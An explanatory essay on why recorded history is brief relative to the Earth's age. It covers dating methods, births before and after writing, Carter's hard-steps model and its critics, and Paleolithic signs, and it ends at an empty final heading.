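# Why recorded history is so short compared with the age of the Earth, and what that implies about the importance of the present era

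## How short is recorded history compared with the age of the Earth?

Recorded history is the period for which written documents exist somewhere in the world. It begins in about 3300 BCE, when administrators in Uruk, a city in what is now southern Iraq, started keeping accounts in signs on clay tablets. Recorded history is therefore about 5,300 years long. Our species, *Homo sapiens*, is about 300,000 years old, and the Earth is about 4.54 billion years old.

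Earth scientists, evolutionary biologists and archaeologists study why recorded history began so late. Philosophers and economists ask whether its brevity is evidence about other things, such as how long humanity will last or whether people alive now have an unusual influence over the future. Both discussions need a timeline with margins of error, because some dates are known to within 1 percent and others depend on how the event is defined.

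### The dates and how they are known

No known rock survives from the formation of the Earth, since plate tectonics has recycled the original crust. The oldest rocks listed in *Age of the Earth*, a summary by the United States Geological Survey, are 4.03 billion years old, and a few Australian zircon crystals are about 4.4 billion. Geologists instead calculated the Earth's age, 4.54 billion years, from lead. Uranium-235 decays into lead-207 faster than uranium-238 decays into lead-206, so the ratio of the two kinds of lead changes predictably over time. Iron meteorites contain a mineral with almost no uranium, so its lead still has the ratio with which the solar system began. Geologists calculated how long the lead in the Earth's oldest ores took to change from that ratio to the one it had when the ores formed. The uncertainty is under 1 percent, but 1 percent of the Earth's age is still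 45 million years, more than 8,000 times the length of recorded history.

Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, since its traces are abundant in rocks from about that time onward. In *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, Westall (2025) calls the signs of life in rocks 3.7 to 3.8 billion years old "tenuous", because chemistry without life can produce similar shapes and similar carbon. Molecular clocks, which estimate when lineages split from the genetic differences between living organisms, put the last common ancestor of all life at about 4.2 billion years ago.

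When animals first evolved is disputed. The oldest unambiguous fossils are 574 million years old, but some researchers have found fatty compounds typical of sponges in rocks older than 635 million years. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* treats such early claims as doubtful. Molecular clocks do not settle the matter, because their estimates depend on the oldest date the modeller allows. In *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026) first based this limit on a Chinese deposit about 590 million years old, which preserves delicate microfossils but no certain animals. They estimated that animals originated 590 million years ago. When they based the limit on older deposits, the estimate rose to between 746 and 791 million years ago. They also examined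 a Mongolian deposit with similar preservation, dating from 550 to 526 million years ago, and found no definite animals there either, although animals undoubtedly existed by then. The lack of animals in the Chinese rocks is thus weak evidence that none had evolved, and the team favours an origin 800 to 700 million years ago.

The key site for *Homo sapiens* is Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Natural radiation slowly builds up stored energy in flint, and fire releases it, so the amount stored shows how long ago a flint was last in a fire. Flints from the site gave an age of 315,000 years, plus or minus 34,000, and a tooth from a human jaw gave 286,000, plus or minus 32,000. Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026), in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, still regard the Jebel Irhoud fossils as the earliest members of the species. There was no first human, however, and our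 lineage goes back further. The same team describes fossils from Casablanca, about 773,000 years old, which they place near its base, and genetic estimates put the split from the Neanderthals and Denisovans at 765,000 to 550,000 years ago. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* uses more guarded wording, saying that fossils that "arguably" resemble our species appear between 300,000 and 243,000 years ago at several African sites.

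Farming has no sharp beginning either. *Let's go fishing* dates the earliest cereals with physical marks of domestication to about 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, around the start of the Holocene, the warm and fairly stable epoch that began about 11,700 years ago. Before that, people gathered wild cereals and perhaps tended them. People domesticated plants or animals independently in at least eleven regions, in most of them later. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unravelling domestication* that many societies managed wild species without fitting the label of forager or farmer.

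Writing grew out of older bookkeeping in a similar way. In *Seals and signs*, Kelley et al. (2024) date the first tablets with numbers to about 3500 BCE, the first phase of the Uruk script to 3350–3200 BCE, and the second to 3200–3000 BCE. They warn that the dating of sites in this period is problematic. The error in these dates is a century or two.

The table converts these dates to a scale on which the Earth's entire age is one calendar year, so one second represents about 144 years.

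| Event | Years ago | On the one-year scale |
|---|---|---|
| Formation of the Earth | 4.54 billion | 1 January, 12:00 a.m. |
| Abundant traces of life | 3.5 billion | 25 March |
| Oldest unambiguous animal fossils | 574 million | 15 November |
| Earliest *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 31 December, 11:25 p.m. |
| Earliest domesticated cereals | 12,000–11,000 | about 80 seconds before midnight |
| Earliest writing | 5,300 | 37 seconds before midnight |
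| 1 CE | 2,000 | 14 seconds before midnight |

Recorded history therefore covers about one part in 860,000 of the Earth's age. If it began in 3200 BCE instead of 3300, it would cover one part in 870,000, or 36 seconds if the Earth's age were compressed into a year, so the uncertainty about the tablets' date hardly matters. Recorded history covers 1.8 percent of the existence of *Homo sapiens*, but this figure is less certain, because the share falls below 1 percent if we count our lineage from the split with the Neanderthals.

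### The time that remains

This timeline also extends into the future. The sun is slowly brightening, which will eventually kill land plants in one of two ways. Warmer, wetter conditions speed up the weathering of silicate rocks, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, so plants may eventually have too little of it to survive. If weathering responds only weakly to temperature, carbon dioxide levels stay higher and the plants overheat instead. Animals depend on plants for food and oxygen, so *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), by the astronomer David Kipping, assumes that the window for intelligent life closes when plants die out, 0.9 billion years from now.

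Most older studies estimated that plants would die out in roughly 1 billion years because there would be too little carbon dioxide. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham et al., 2024) raised the estimate to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years, using newer data on weathering. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) used a three-dimensional climate model to estimate the limits under strong and weak weathering. With strong weathering, carbon dioxide falls below the conventional limit for plants after 1.35 billion years, though cacti and similar plants might survive until 1.84 billion. With weak weathering, it becomes too hot for most land plants after 1.68 billion years and for all of them after 1.87 billion.

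The reliability of the longer figures depends on processes that nobody has measured well. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added seafloor weathering to the 2024 model and found that a strong effect would shorten the biosphere's future by about 300 million years. They also let the supply of volcanic carbon dioxide vary at random. In the most variable setting, with larger swings than those in reconstructions of the past, 84 percent of simulated biospheres died within 800 million years, compared with fewer than 1 percent in a less variable setting. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the biosphere will likely survive for more than 1 billion years.

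A fair summary of the estimates is that complex life has another 1 to 1.9 billion years. Even 1 billion years is nearly 190,000 times as long as recorded history so far. If the Earth's history to date is compressed into one calendar year, the remaining time would add 80 to 150 days. Between 70 and 82 percent of the time from the Earth's formation to the end of complex life has passed. The length of that whole span is also evidence about how improbable our evolution was.

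### Counting lives instead of years

Counting births instead of years gives a quite different picture of the human past, because the population was very small for most of the species' existence.

The usual source is Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which arrives at 117 billion births up to 2022. The method is simple. It starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, takes rough world populations at a series of later dates (5 million in 8000 BCE, 300 million in 1 CE), assumes steady growth in between and applies a birth rate to each period. The table has no row for the invention of writing, but the same assumptions supply one. If a population P grows at a steady rate r and has b births per person per year, the number of births in T years is

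b × P × (e^(rT) − 1) / r.

For the world's population to grow from 5 million to 300 million in the 8,000 years after 8000 BCE, it had to grow by about 0.05 percent a year. The Population Reference Bureau assumes 80 births a year for every 1,000 people. At these rates, 7.9 billion people were born between 8000 BCE and 3300 BCE, when writing began. Adding the 9 billion born earlier gives about 17 billion people born before writing, compared with about 100 billion since.

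| Starting point | Share of the species' 300,000 years | Share of all births |
|---|---|---|
| 8000 BCE (early farming) | 3.3% | 92% |
| 3300 BCE (writing) | 1.8% | 86% |
| 1 CE | 0.7% | 53% |

The total is uncertain. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a recount on a website about the lives of ordinary people in the past, puts it at 66 billion, with a range of 55 to 82 billion. Its main criticism is that the Bureau assumes a life expectancy of 10 to 12 years for most of the past, when census papyri from Roman Egypt suggest 20 to 25 and no documented population has sustained anything so low. Longer lives mean fewer births for the same population. The criticism looks right, although the recount's own Stone Age populations are largely guesses by an AI model, perhaps wrong by a factor of two.

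The dispute matters fairly little here. By the recount's figures, just under 90 percent of all births fall after 3000 BCE, and doubling the number of Stone Age births would lower that only to about 86 percent. The date after which half of all people were born changes more, from about 190 CE under the Bureau's assumptions to 1121 under the recount's.

Although recorded history is very short in years, 86 percent of the people who have ever lived were alive while writing existed somewhere. They did not necessarily leave a record. The earliest script is known only from southern Iraq, and for a long time almost everyone lived in places where nobody wrote. Even in societies with scribes, most people could not read or write until recent centuries.

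### Why documents became the boundary

Calling those 5,300 years "history" and everything earlier "prehistory" was a choice, and scholars explain it differently. The historian David Christian (2011) gives a practical reason in *A Single Historical Continuum*. Until the middle of the twentieth century, written documents were the only reliable way to date past events. Geologists could put layers of rock in order, but they could not tell within several orders of magnitude how old a layer was. Without dates, historians could not put events in sequence, and so could not argue seriously about their causes. A French handbook of 1898 by Langlois and Seignobos summarized the position as "No documents, no history."

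Daniel Lord Smail, a historian at Harvard University, puts more weight on religion. European scholars had long begun their universal histories with the Creation, which Archbishop James Ussher placed in 4004 BCE. When geology and archaeology made that date untenable, the German historian Leopold von Ranke argued that historians must work from documents and leave the primeval world to theology and science. Histories still began at roughly the time of the biblical Creation, but in Mesopotamia instead of Eden.

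Smail concedes that doubts about prehistory were reasonable while nobody could date it, so the two accounts are compatible for the nineteenth century but not later. Most history courses kept starting at about the same point even after physics made it possible to date prehistory, which suggests that habit and inherited tradition had a good deal to do with where they began.

Radioactive dating removed the obstacle, because radioactive elements decay at a fixed rate. After one half-life, half of the original atoms remain; after two, a quarter. A sample that still has a fraction f of its original atoms is therefore log₂(1/f) half-lives old. Ernest Rutherford used this principle in 1905 to date a piece of uranium ore to about 500 million years. In the years after the Second World War, Willard Libby applied it to carbon-14, which living things take in until they die. Its half-life is about 5,600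 years in Christian's account, so a piece of charcoal with a quarter of its carbon-14 left is some 11,200 years old. Carbon-14 dating works back to about 50,000 years ago, with corrections from tree rings because the amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied. Elements with longer half-lives can date older material, and in 1953 Clair Patterson used uranium and lead in meteorites to obtain the first accurate age of the Earth. Since then, researchers have been able to date events from long before writing began, though the evidence for them is of a different kind.

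### Three delays

Recorded history is short because writing came so late. The first *Homo sapiens* appeared about 4.54 billion years after the Earth formed. Close to 290,000 more years passed before anyone grew domesticated cereals, and then another 6,000 or so before anyone wrote.

Recorded history is short compared with the age of the Earth almost entirely because humans evolved so late. If the first humans had been able to write, the record would be 300,000 years long and would still cover only one part in 15,000 of the Earth's age. The record is short compared with the age of our species mostly because humans took so long to start farming. If writing had arrived together with farming, the record would be only about twice its present length.

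Drawing conclusions from such delays requires some terms from probability theory, which a bus route can illustrate. Suppose a newcomer to a town knows that 80 percent of buses on a busy route are full and the rest are empty, while on a quiet route only 20 percent are full. She thinks there is a 25 percent chance that her own route is busy. This probability, held before seeing the evidence, is her *prior*. She then sees a full bus go by, which is four times as likely on a busy route as on a quiet one. This ratio is the *Bayes factor*. It multiplies her odds from 1 to 3 up to 4 to 3, so her new probability, the *posterior*, is 57 percent. Now suppose that she had instead stayed at home and phoned a friend who was already on one of the buses, and he told her it was full. He would have said so on either kind of route, because the empty buses have no passengers to answer a phone. The Bayes factor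 is therefore 1, and her estimate should stay at 25 percent. A bias that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed is called an *observation selection effect*. People who ask how long a planet usually takes to produce a species that writes are in the friend's position, because only a planet that has produced such a species has anyone on it to ask the question.

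## Why did beings able to write appear so late in the Earth's life?

The physicist Brandon Carter used this selection effect to explain why humans appeared only when the Earth was already old. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), he accepted that our existence does not show that intelligence arises easily, but argued that the date it arose is informative.

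### Carter's three timescales

Carter compared three lengths of time:

- The needed time is how long evolution would take, on average, to produce a scientific civilisation on a planet like the Earth if conditions stayed favourable for ever. Nobody knows how to calculate it.
- The actual time is how long evolution took here. Carter used a round figure of 4 billion years.
- The available time is how long conditions stay favourable. Carter used 10 billion years, roughly the period for which the sun burns hydrogen steadily.

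The time evolution took to produce beings able to write is within a factor of about two of the time the sun allows for it. Carter thought this coincidence deserved an explanation because the two times have unrelated causes. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, while the sun burns slowly because gravity is weak.

If the needed time were much shorter than the available time, humans should have appeared early. For example, if our evolution had depended on a single chance event with an average wait of half a billion years, the probability of waiting 4.5 billion years or more would be e^(−9), or about 1 in 8,000. Carter rejected this case because he could think of no reason why humans should have arrived so much later than expected.

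He also set aside the case in which the needed time and the available time are about equal. The needed time could be anything from millions of years to many trillions, so it would be unlikely to match the lifetime of a star. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) roughly checks this reasoning using lists of unrelated quantities. Of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes, only 38 have a half-life between a tenth of a year and ten years, so a half-life picked at random will rarely be close to one year. Across three such examples, near-matches made up 2.6 percent of cases on average. The check depends on the assumption that the needed time could have varied as widely as half-lives do.

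The remaining case is that the needed time is much longer than the available time. Most planets like ours would then never produce a civilisation. The few that did would have to do so before their time ran out, but probably not very early, since an early success is even less likely than a late one. Their inhabitants would therefore find, as we do, that the actual time was comparable with the available time. Carter called this "rather strong evidence" that the needed time is far longer than the sun's lifetime, and concluded that civilisations like ours must be extremely rare.

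### The arithmetic of hard steps

Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through a small number of *hard steps*, changes that were needed for humans to exist and that would each take longer, on average, than the planet's *habitable lifetime*. The habitable lifetime is the whole span, past and future, during which the planet can support complex life. Changes that happen readily do not count as hard steps, such as the evolution of eyes, which occurred in perhaps 40 separate lineages.

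If a single hard step has the same small chance λ of happening each year, the average wait is 1/λ, and the probability that it happens in year s is λe^(−λs). Because the average wait is far longer than the habitable lifetime t, λs stays close to zero and the exponential stays close to 1, so the probability is practically the same in every year. The step never happens on most planets, but where it does, any date between 0 and t is equally likely, and the average date is halfway through the habitable lifetime.

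With n hard steps that must happen in a fixed order, every possible set of dates in the right order again has practically the same probability. The dates behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length t and read from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces: the wait before each step, and the time left over after the last one. Chance favours none of these pieces over the others, so each has an average length of t/(n + 1). The mth step therefore falls, on average, at

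m × t / (n + 1).

The chances λ no longer appear in the formula. Even if one step is a million times harder than another, the two take equally long on average on the rare planets that complete both in time. Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about these models since the 1990s, calls this result non-intuitive in *New Hard Steps Results*. The difficulty affects only how many planets succeed. If a planet needs two steps and each has an average wait of 100 habitable lifetimes, its chance of completing both in time is about 1 in 20,000.

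The same picture shows why success tends to come late. All n steps are complete by date s only if all n random points lie to the left of s, and the probability of that is (s/t)ⁿ. With one hard step, half of the successful planets finish in the first half of their habitable lifetime, but only 1 in 32 do with five.

To estimate n for the Earth, we set the average date of the last step, n × t/(n + 1), equal to the date when humans appeared. This gives the rule of thumb that the best-fitting number of hard steps is the time already elapsed divided by the time remaining.

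| Habitable lifetime (billion years) | Time remaining (billion years) | Best-fitting number of hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 6.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 5.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Assuming 10 billion years in 1983, Carter arrived at one step or at most two. This surprised him, because the fossil record had given him the impression of many difficult advances, perhaps several tens. He saw two possible explanations. Either the climate would fail long before the sun did, which would allow more steps, or most of the apparent advances were not needed for a civilisation. He preferred the second. Later climate models supported the first, so Carter (2007) raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* He added that two steps would be more likely if the Earth turned out to have 2 billion years left. The most recent estimates of the remaining time run up to 1.9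 billion years and have moved part of the way back towards that figure.

Our date of arrival is weak evidence about the exact number of hard steps. If the Earth's habitable lifetime is 5.5 billion years, an arrival at 4.5 billion years is only a little over twice as likely with five hard steps as with one.

### Which steps were hard?

Carter's 2007 list of hard steps has six entries: the origin of life, bacteria that release oxygen by photosynthesis (about 3.5 billion years ago), cells with a nucleus (between 2.5 and 1.8 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion), large animals (0.6 billion) and human civilisation. The first is doubtful because life seems to have started soon after the Earth became habitable, whereas a hard step should have taken most of a billion years. Carter suggested that life may have begun on Mars, which became habitable earlier, and reached the Earth in meteorites.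 Otherwise, he counted five steps.

No proposed list of difficult evolutionary steps includes writing. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that only two thresholds were fundamentally difficult, the genetic code and symbolic language. Each requires a code and something that can interpret it, and neither part is much use without the other. Cells, for instance, read their genes with molecular machinery that the genes themselves specify. Prokopenko and colleagues treat writing as a secondary development that amplifies and stabilises language. Their argument is a conjecture based on the structure of codes rather than on dates. If it is right, beings able to write appeared late because it took 4.5 billion years for a species with language to appear.

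### Estimating the difficulty from the fossil record

Carter assumed that some steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead estimated the difficulty of up to four chosen steps: the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. They assumed that each step has a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one is complete.

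Their prior reflects almost total ignorance by giving equal probability to every order of magnitude of the average wait, from about the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated it on the fossil dates. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the likelihood of those dates by the probability that all the steps would happen within the Earth's habitable lifetime, since nobody could observe any other outcome.

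With three steps (life, cells with a nucleus, intelligence), the prior gave a 27 percent probability that a planet like the Earth had a better than 1 in 100 chance of producing intelligence in time. Updating on the dates reduced this to 0.2 percent and raised the probability that the chance was below 1 in 10²⁴ from 16 to 70 percent. The observable universe has on the order of 10²⁴ stars, so we could easily be alone in it.

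The fossil dates count against easy evolution, but they leave open whether intelligence is rare or almost unique. A step that took a billion years here very probably does not take a million years on average. But an average wait of a trillion years fits the dates just as well as one of a trillion trillion, because observers would see much the same dates in both cases. The extreme figures therefore depend on the longest average wait that the prior allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that, in a three-step model, capping every average wait at 40 billion years would leave a 10 percent probability that intelligence had a better than 1 in 10 chance of evolving. They consider such a cap unreasonable, because a step that requires one rare combination of many elements could take almost any length of time. That seems fair, but their judgement rests on biochemistry rather than on the fossil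 dates.

Their result also depends on treating our own existence as uninformative. The self-indication assumption instead treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Under it, hypotheses that make intelligence common gain so much probability that extremely slow steps are ruled out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that the same assumption would make an enormous or infinite universe almost certain before anyone had looked at the astronomical evidence.

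Of the steps that led to beings able to write, the origin of life has the weakest case for being hard. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, compared the hypotheses that life starts quickly and that it starts slowly on planets like the Earth. Oceans formed about 4.4 billion years ago, so if the last common ancestor of all life lived 4.2 billion years ago, as molecular clocks indicate, life took at most 0.2 billion years to start. For dates like these, the minimum odds in favour of a quick start are the biosphere's lifespan divided by twice the delay, or 13 to 1 for a lifespan of 5.3 billion years. If the oldest fossils that Kipping accepts, from 3.7 billion years ago, are used instead, the minimum odds are less than 4 to 1.

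If the origin of life and the arrival of intelligence are both hard steps, their dates are like two random points on a line 5.3 billion years long. The earlier point has about a 1 in 13 chance of falling within the first 0.2 billion years. If life instead tends to start quickly, an early date is practically certain.

Kipping's odds that life starts readily exceed 10 to 1, a common threshold for strong evidence, whatever lifespan he assumes for the biosphere. He notes that further study may overturn the date of the common ancestor, and that planets like the Earth could be rare. The odds also depend on the number of other hard steps. If the origin of life were the first of five hard steps, its date would be the earliest of five random points in time, and such an early start would happen about 18 percent of the time. The odds would then be between 5 and 6 to 1. This is still evidence that life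 starts readily, but it is not overwhelming, and it is not evidence about the later steps.

### The time the Earth needed to change

In Carter's model, waiting for the next hard step is the only cause of delay. Andrew Watson, an Earth-system scientist at the University of Exeter, argues in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) that some biological innovations also caused important delays, because they took hundreds of millions of years to transform the planet and the next step could not happen until they had done so.

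His clearest example is oxygen. Bacteria were releasing it by about 2.9 billion years ago, but the early Earth was full of substances that reacted with it, so it began to accumulate in the atmosphere only about 2.45 billion years ago, in the Great Oxidation Event. Watson allows roughly half a billion years for this delay. He allows another billion or more between the first cells with a nucleus and the upheavals that preceded the spread of animals. By his reconstruction, descendants of those cells colonised the land, weathered its rocks and drew down carbon dioxide. This cooled the planet into severe glaciations, after which animals diversified.

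The delays are easy to add to the model. If the next step is impossible for a total of Δ years, we remove those years from the habitable lifetime, apply the usual formula to the rest and add them back. The last of n steps then falls, on average, at

(n × t + Δ) / (n + 1).

Watson uses a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years, of which 80 percent had passed when humans appeared. The best fit is four hard steps if there are no delays, or between two and three if there are delays of 1.5 billion years.

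One of these steps is the appearance of humans. For the others, Watson looked for changes that happened only once and were well separated in time. His candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and cells with a nucleus. All photosynthetic plants and algae got the ability from bacteria that their ancestors absorbed, so no other group seems to have evolved it independently. Watson is less sure about cells with a nucleus, because they appeared fairly soon after oxygen did and may have been a likely consequence of it. Complex multicellular bodies do not qualify, because they evolved several times.

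### An account without hard steps

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), the geobiologist Daniel Mills and three colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. In their view, Carter was too quick to reject the possibility that intelligent life needs relatively little time to evolve. He could think of no reason for a long delay, but Earth scientists can think of several. Mills and his colleagues propose that each major change happened reasonably soon after the global environment first permitted it, and that humans appeared late because the environment they needed also appeared late.

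The evidence about how much oxygen a species needs is best for humans. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, we need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of the Earth's history. Fires in the open air need even more, about 88 percent of today's level, so a species could not have burned fuel for industry much earlier either. If the air stays breathable for humans for another billion years, we arrived less than a third of the way through the period when we could breathe it, so we are not late by that measure.

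The evidence is more mixed for the earlier steps. Cells with a nucleus probably needed a little oxygen, which was available from the Great Oxidation Event onward, but their oldest fossils are more than half a billion years younger than that event. How much oxygen the first animals needed is unknown. Oxygen cannot explain when oxygen-releasing photosynthesis began. Some researchers think it could not begin until the oceans had cooled below about 70°C, but many climate modellers think the oceans were never that hot.

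Supporters of the hard-steps model usually argue that a change must have been improbable if it happened only once in the Earth's history. Mills and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this inference.

The change may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving. Most algae and plants descend from a single cell that absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long regarded this event as unique, until they learned that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something similar only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If such a small group had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know it had existed.

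The first lineage to make a change may also have prevented others from repeating it. Once efficient photosynthetic bacteria filled the oceans, a newly evolved, less efficient photosynthesizer would have had little chance against them. Finally, a successful change can destroy the conditions it arose from. Life probably began in an environment without oxygen. Once bacteria had added oxygen to the air, existing life could continue, but life could hardly have started again.

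These are good reasons not to conclude that a step was difficult just because it happened only once, although they do not show that any particular step was easy. They also apply less well to human intelligence than to the other candidates. Mills and colleagues suggest that our ancestors may have driven out competitors such as the Neanderthals. That could explain why only one species this intelligent exists today, but not why none is known from the hundreds of millions of years before humans existed. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years.

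Oxygen explains why humans could not have come earlier, but its rise also needs an explanation. Carter argued in 2007 that biological evolution produced this rise, which therefore counted as one of the hard steps. Mills and colleagues reply that once bacteria were producing oxygen, its accumulation may have been only a matter of time. They concede that if the rise of oxygen was improbable, a version of the hard-steps model would survive, with geological steps in place of biological ones. Carter's coincidence also needs a new explanation, because if geology set a schedule of some 4 billion years, it is not obvious why that is so close to the time the sun allows. Mills and colleagues point out that the schedule may run faster or slower on other planets. If so, there is still a selection effect, because observers evolve only on planets where the schedule runs fast enough.

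Repeated catastrophes may also have delayed intelligence by undoing evolutionary steps already taken. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall examine this hypothesis in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* by adding such disasters to Carter's model.

### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, answered Mills and colleagues by distinguishing several ways a planet can reach its next stage. An outside condition may have to change first, or a process of roughly fixed length may have to finish. Reaching the stage may instead take repeated tries at a rare solution, as in Carter's hard steps. Or there may be only one chance, with a permanent result. Hanson grants that any one of the known transitions could have been a matter of waiting, but he objects to the pattern they form together.

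One objection is that the transitions are spread fairly evenly over the Earth's history, with gaps similar in length to the time the Earth has left. Hard steps produce this pattern, whereas a series of unrelated environmental changes would produce it only by coincidence. Mills and colleagues accept that the even spacing makes the hard-steps model more plausible. The gaps between their own five candidates average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three.

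However, the even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. Hard steps are evenly spaced only on average, and on any single planet their dates are as irregular as random points. If the four gaps between five hard steps were drawn at random, the longest would be less than three times the shortest in only about one case in ten. The Earth's record is therefore more regular than the model would normally predict. Part of this regularity probably arises because Watson and others require candidate steps to be well spaced. Hanson's point still holds for scale, since the gaps are similar in length to the time remaining when they could have been a thousand times shorter.

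Hanson's other objection is that the universe looks empty. He estimates that civilisations that expand visibly through space arise roughly once per million galaxies, so something must stop nearly every planet from producing one. If every step up to our own stage is likely, the obstacle must be either something that has only one chance to go right, such as a planet's starting conditions, or something still ahead of us. Hanson complains that Mills and colleagues never address the second possibility, although they expect signs of technology to be common on old planets like the Earth. They do mention that many astronomers find the lack of alien signals unsurprising because searches have covered so little of the sky. This reasonably explains why we would miss faint radio signals, but it is a weaker explanation for why we see no civilisations that have rebuilt whole galaxies.

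### What other planets could show

Telescopes that analyse the atmospheres of planets around other stars could help to decide between these accounts. If Mills and colleagues are right, atmospheres like those from each stage of the Earth's history should be common on Earth-like planets, with younger planets having air like the early Earth's and older ones having plenty of oxygen. Under Watson's version of the hard-steps model, simple life may be common, but almost no planet should have an atmosphere made rich in oxygen by photosynthesis.

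Oxygen alone would not prove that a planet has life, because it can build up without life, for example when a planet loses its water and the hydrogen escapes to space. So Watson recommends looking for oxygen together with methane. The two gases react with each other, so finding both would mean that something was constantly replacing them.

Finding both gases on many planets would show that photosynthesis was not a hard step, and Carter accepted that this could refute his five- and six-step versions. It would not refute a version in which the hard steps came later, such as cells with a nucleus and human intelligence. Only signs of technology would test the last step directly. Failing to find oxygen would also be ambiguous, since it could mean that photosynthesis is improbable or that few planets have the right starting chemistry.

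Red dwarfs provide another test. These small stars can last for a trillion years, so if their planets were as suitable for life as the Earth, hard steps would be far more likely to be completed there than around a shorter-lived star like the Sun. Because we orbit the Sun, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that some other factor must make the surroundings of red dwarfs more than 10,000 times less favourable to complex life. Evidence that planets around red dwarfs are suitable for complex life would count against their model.

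### Luck, selection or schedule

In Carter's account, the Earth was lucky to produce anyone who could write, since nearly all similar planets fail to. Selection explains why this happened late, because the planets that succeed mostly do so towards the end of their habitable lifetime. If there are several hard steps, most writers anywhere will find that their planet is old and that their records cover very little of its past.

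Mills and colleagues argue that beings like us evolved late because the Earth took about 4 billion years to develop air that people could breathe. After that, something like us had a good chance of evolving. If they are right, our existence required much less luck, and our late arrival reflects the chemistry of the atmosphere and isn't evidence that intelligence is unlikely to evolve.

Watson's mixture of the two fits the present evidence best. For most of the Earth's history there was too little oxygen for humans to appear, so at least part of the delay followed a schedule. But no one has shown that the schedule was bound to finish before the sun became too hot, or that a species with language was likely to evolve once it finished. The air was breathable for 400 million years before any known species wrote, which suggests that at least the last step was not quick.

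## Why did humans live for about 300,000 years before writing anything down?

Oxygen cannot explain why our species took nearly 300,000 years to start keeping records, because the air was breathable long before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Humans were probably also intelligent enough to write long before they did. Children from every living population can learn to read and write, including those whose ancestors never did, so the ability is probably older than the separation of those populations, which happened tens of thousands of years before the first tablets.

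### Marks before writing

People also made deliberate marks long before they wrote. Most known geometric signs from the Old Stone Age are between 10,000 and 100,000 years old, and a few are older, according to *SignBase, a collection of geometric signs on mobile objects in the Paleolithic*. The earliest signs probably did not have specific meanings. Aarhus University's *Why humans started using symbols* describes experiments on engravings made over about 40,000 years. The later engravings were easier to notice and remember, looked more deliberate, and had a style particular to each site. The researchers concluded that the engravings served as decoration and as marks of group identity, not as words.

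Later signs are harder to interpret. Bentz and Dutkiewicz studied 260 tools, figurines and ornaments from caves in south-western Germany, carved between 43,000 and 34,000 years ago, in *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026). The objects carry more than 3,000 crosses, dots, notches and other signs. Bentz and Dutkiewicz converted the signs into strings of characters and measured how varied each string was and how often the same sign appeared twice in a row. They did the same for clay tablets from Uruk and for modern writing. Their classification programs could not reliably tell the cave signs from the earliest tablets, which date from 3500 to 3350 BCE, but could tell the cave signs from modern writing almost perfectly.

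Writing in the strict sense represents speech, so a reader can recover the words from the marks. The cave signs almost certainly do not represent speech, because they repeat the same mark several times in a row, and spoken languages rarely repeat an element that way. A typical object has two crosses, then eight notches, then four more notches.

Sproat and Núñez, in *Symbolic precursors to writing*, doubt that the cave signs had any meaning. Researchers who classified the marks agreed with each other only moderately, after correcting for chance. The strings from the caves and the earliest tablets are also similarly short, with medians of eight and seven signs respectively, and short strings tend to look alike on such measures. Bentz and Dutkiewicz had found that length predicted their measures only weakly, which answers part of this criticism. But they did not compare the cave signs with pure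 decoration, and Sproat had earlier shown that even the stars painted on Pennsylvania barns can statistically resemble a sign system.

The placement of the signs is the best evidence that the carvers followed shared conventions. They carved crosses on mammoths, horses and tools but never on human figures, and dots on humans and lions but never on tools. This shows that people 40,000 years ago could keep a standard set of marks in use for many generations, but not that the marks meant anything, since a decorative tradition could have such rules too.

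The people who made the cave signs did not develop them further. The variety of signs stayed about the same for some 10,000 years, and then the signs disappeared. In Uruk, by contrast, the number of different signs rose from 47 to 838 within about 350 years. The people of Uruk had harvests, herds and workers to account for. Foragers had little that needed a written record, so the late arrival of farming explains much of why writing came late.

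### Too little carbon dioxide, too little rain, too much change

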